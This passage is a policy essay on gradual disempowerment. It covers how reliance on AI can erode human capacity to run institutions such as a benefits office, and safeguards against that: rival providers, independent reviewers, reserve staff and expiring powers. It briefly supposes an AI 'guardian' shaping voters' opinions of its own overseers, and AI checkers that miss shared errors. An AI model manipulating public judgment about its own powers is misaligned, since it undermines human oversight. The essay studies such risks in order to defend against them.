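The number of staff matters as much as their skill. Suppose the benefits office where Priya works gets 10,000 claims a week, and one person can assess 25. Without AI, the office needs 400 assessors. With AI, it keeps only 40. If the AI stops working, those 40 can decide 1,000 claims a week, so the backlog grows by 9,000. After a month, about 36,000 people are waiting. If the AI never returns, the office has to train another 360 assessors, and the only people who can train them are the 40 who are busy deciding claims.

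Even before AI has fully taken over, a society may lose the ability to go back to relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. A student who expects AI to assess benefit claims won't train as an assessor, even if the benefits office still needs one. The resulting shortage gives the office another reason to buy the AI.

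The rules could also become too complicated for people to use. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems drafting laws that suit machines better than human readers. If the benefit rules grew from 50 pages to 50,000, even 400 experienced assessors couldn't take over. Parliament would first have to write rules that people could apply.

### Is this different from relying on electricity?

Modern societies already depend on things that most people can't provide or check. Hardly anyone could restore a power grid, and a city would be in serious trouble within days without one. People also trust pilots, pharmacists and judges whose work they don't understand. Society doesn't expect each household to generate its own power or test its own medicines. If a guardian did one narrow job reliably, and engineers could repair or replace it, society could reasonably depend on it too.

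Human experts protect the people who depend on them in ways that a thousand copies of one AI model do not automatically. Experts can make mistakes independently of one another, train successors and refuse to do something they think is wrong. They also live in the society they serve, so they suffer if its hospitals and courts stop working.

A power grid lacks most of these protections too, but it doesn't advise people on whether to keep using electricity. A guardian might advise them on whether to trust a rival or renew its powers. Society would then be relying on the guardian to help judge whether it should rely on the guardian. The comparison with infrastructure is therefore reassuring about a guardian that detects scams, but much less so about one that shapes voters' opinions of the people who run it.

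### Could safeguards keep the way back open?

Rival providers would help most against outages and control by a single company. If one company shut down or began to manipulate its users, they could move to another, provided they could take their data with them. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that rivals offer less protection against errors that different companies' models share. Asking one AI to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, the judges marked mistakes they shared as correct and so overrated less accurate models.

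Buyers could look for systems that make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting answers about particular people. A benefits office and the tribunal that hears its appeals could each use a different one of these models. For writing, *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that using several assistants might expose people to more ideas than using one, though it could also be more distracting.

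A right to contest decisions gives people a way to correct mistakes, and courts have already dealt with some AI errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Anyone could check the chatbot's answer against the airline's fare rules, whereas a disabled claimant may not be able to tell why an AI refused her claim.

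Reviewers also need information that the AI didn't supply. Li and colleagues prove that adding checkers doesn't help when they all read the same incomplete record. Five officials who read only an AI's summary of a claim can't discover that the summary left out a specialist's letter. At least one has to open the original file or speak to the claimant. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to reverse an AI's output, but they also need enough time to find out when they should. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, and that people then can't effectively contest decisions.

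Reserve human capacity means keeping enough trained people to do essential work without the AI. For short failures, this costs less than it might seem, because only urgent work has to continue. If a tenth of the claims at Priya's office are urgent, 40 assessors can handle them while the other claims wait. The assessors would need regular practice on complete claims, and paper or offline records in case the network failed. This reserve would not be enough if the AI became permanently unavailable, so the office would also need a plan to train more assessors quickly.

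Planned expiry would end a guardian's powers on a set date unless lawmakers renewed them. The AI Nanny's 200-year limit is too long to work well, since everyone who approved the arrangement might be gone by then. A limit of two or three years would make lawmakers review it regularly. But if the office using the AI could no longer work without it, they would have to renew its powers whatever they thought of its performance. To prevent this, they could make renewal depend on a week-long rehearsal without the AI, with independent inspectors publishing the results.

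All four safeguards cost money or slow work down, which gives institutions a reason to weaken them. Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because a company or country that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They want governments to coordinate internationally and to track human influence over time, for instance by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Rehearsals could provide another measure. If the benefits office decided 1,000 claims without the AI one year and only 600 the next, Parliament would know that the office was losing its ability to work without the AI, and there would still be assessors left to train new ones.
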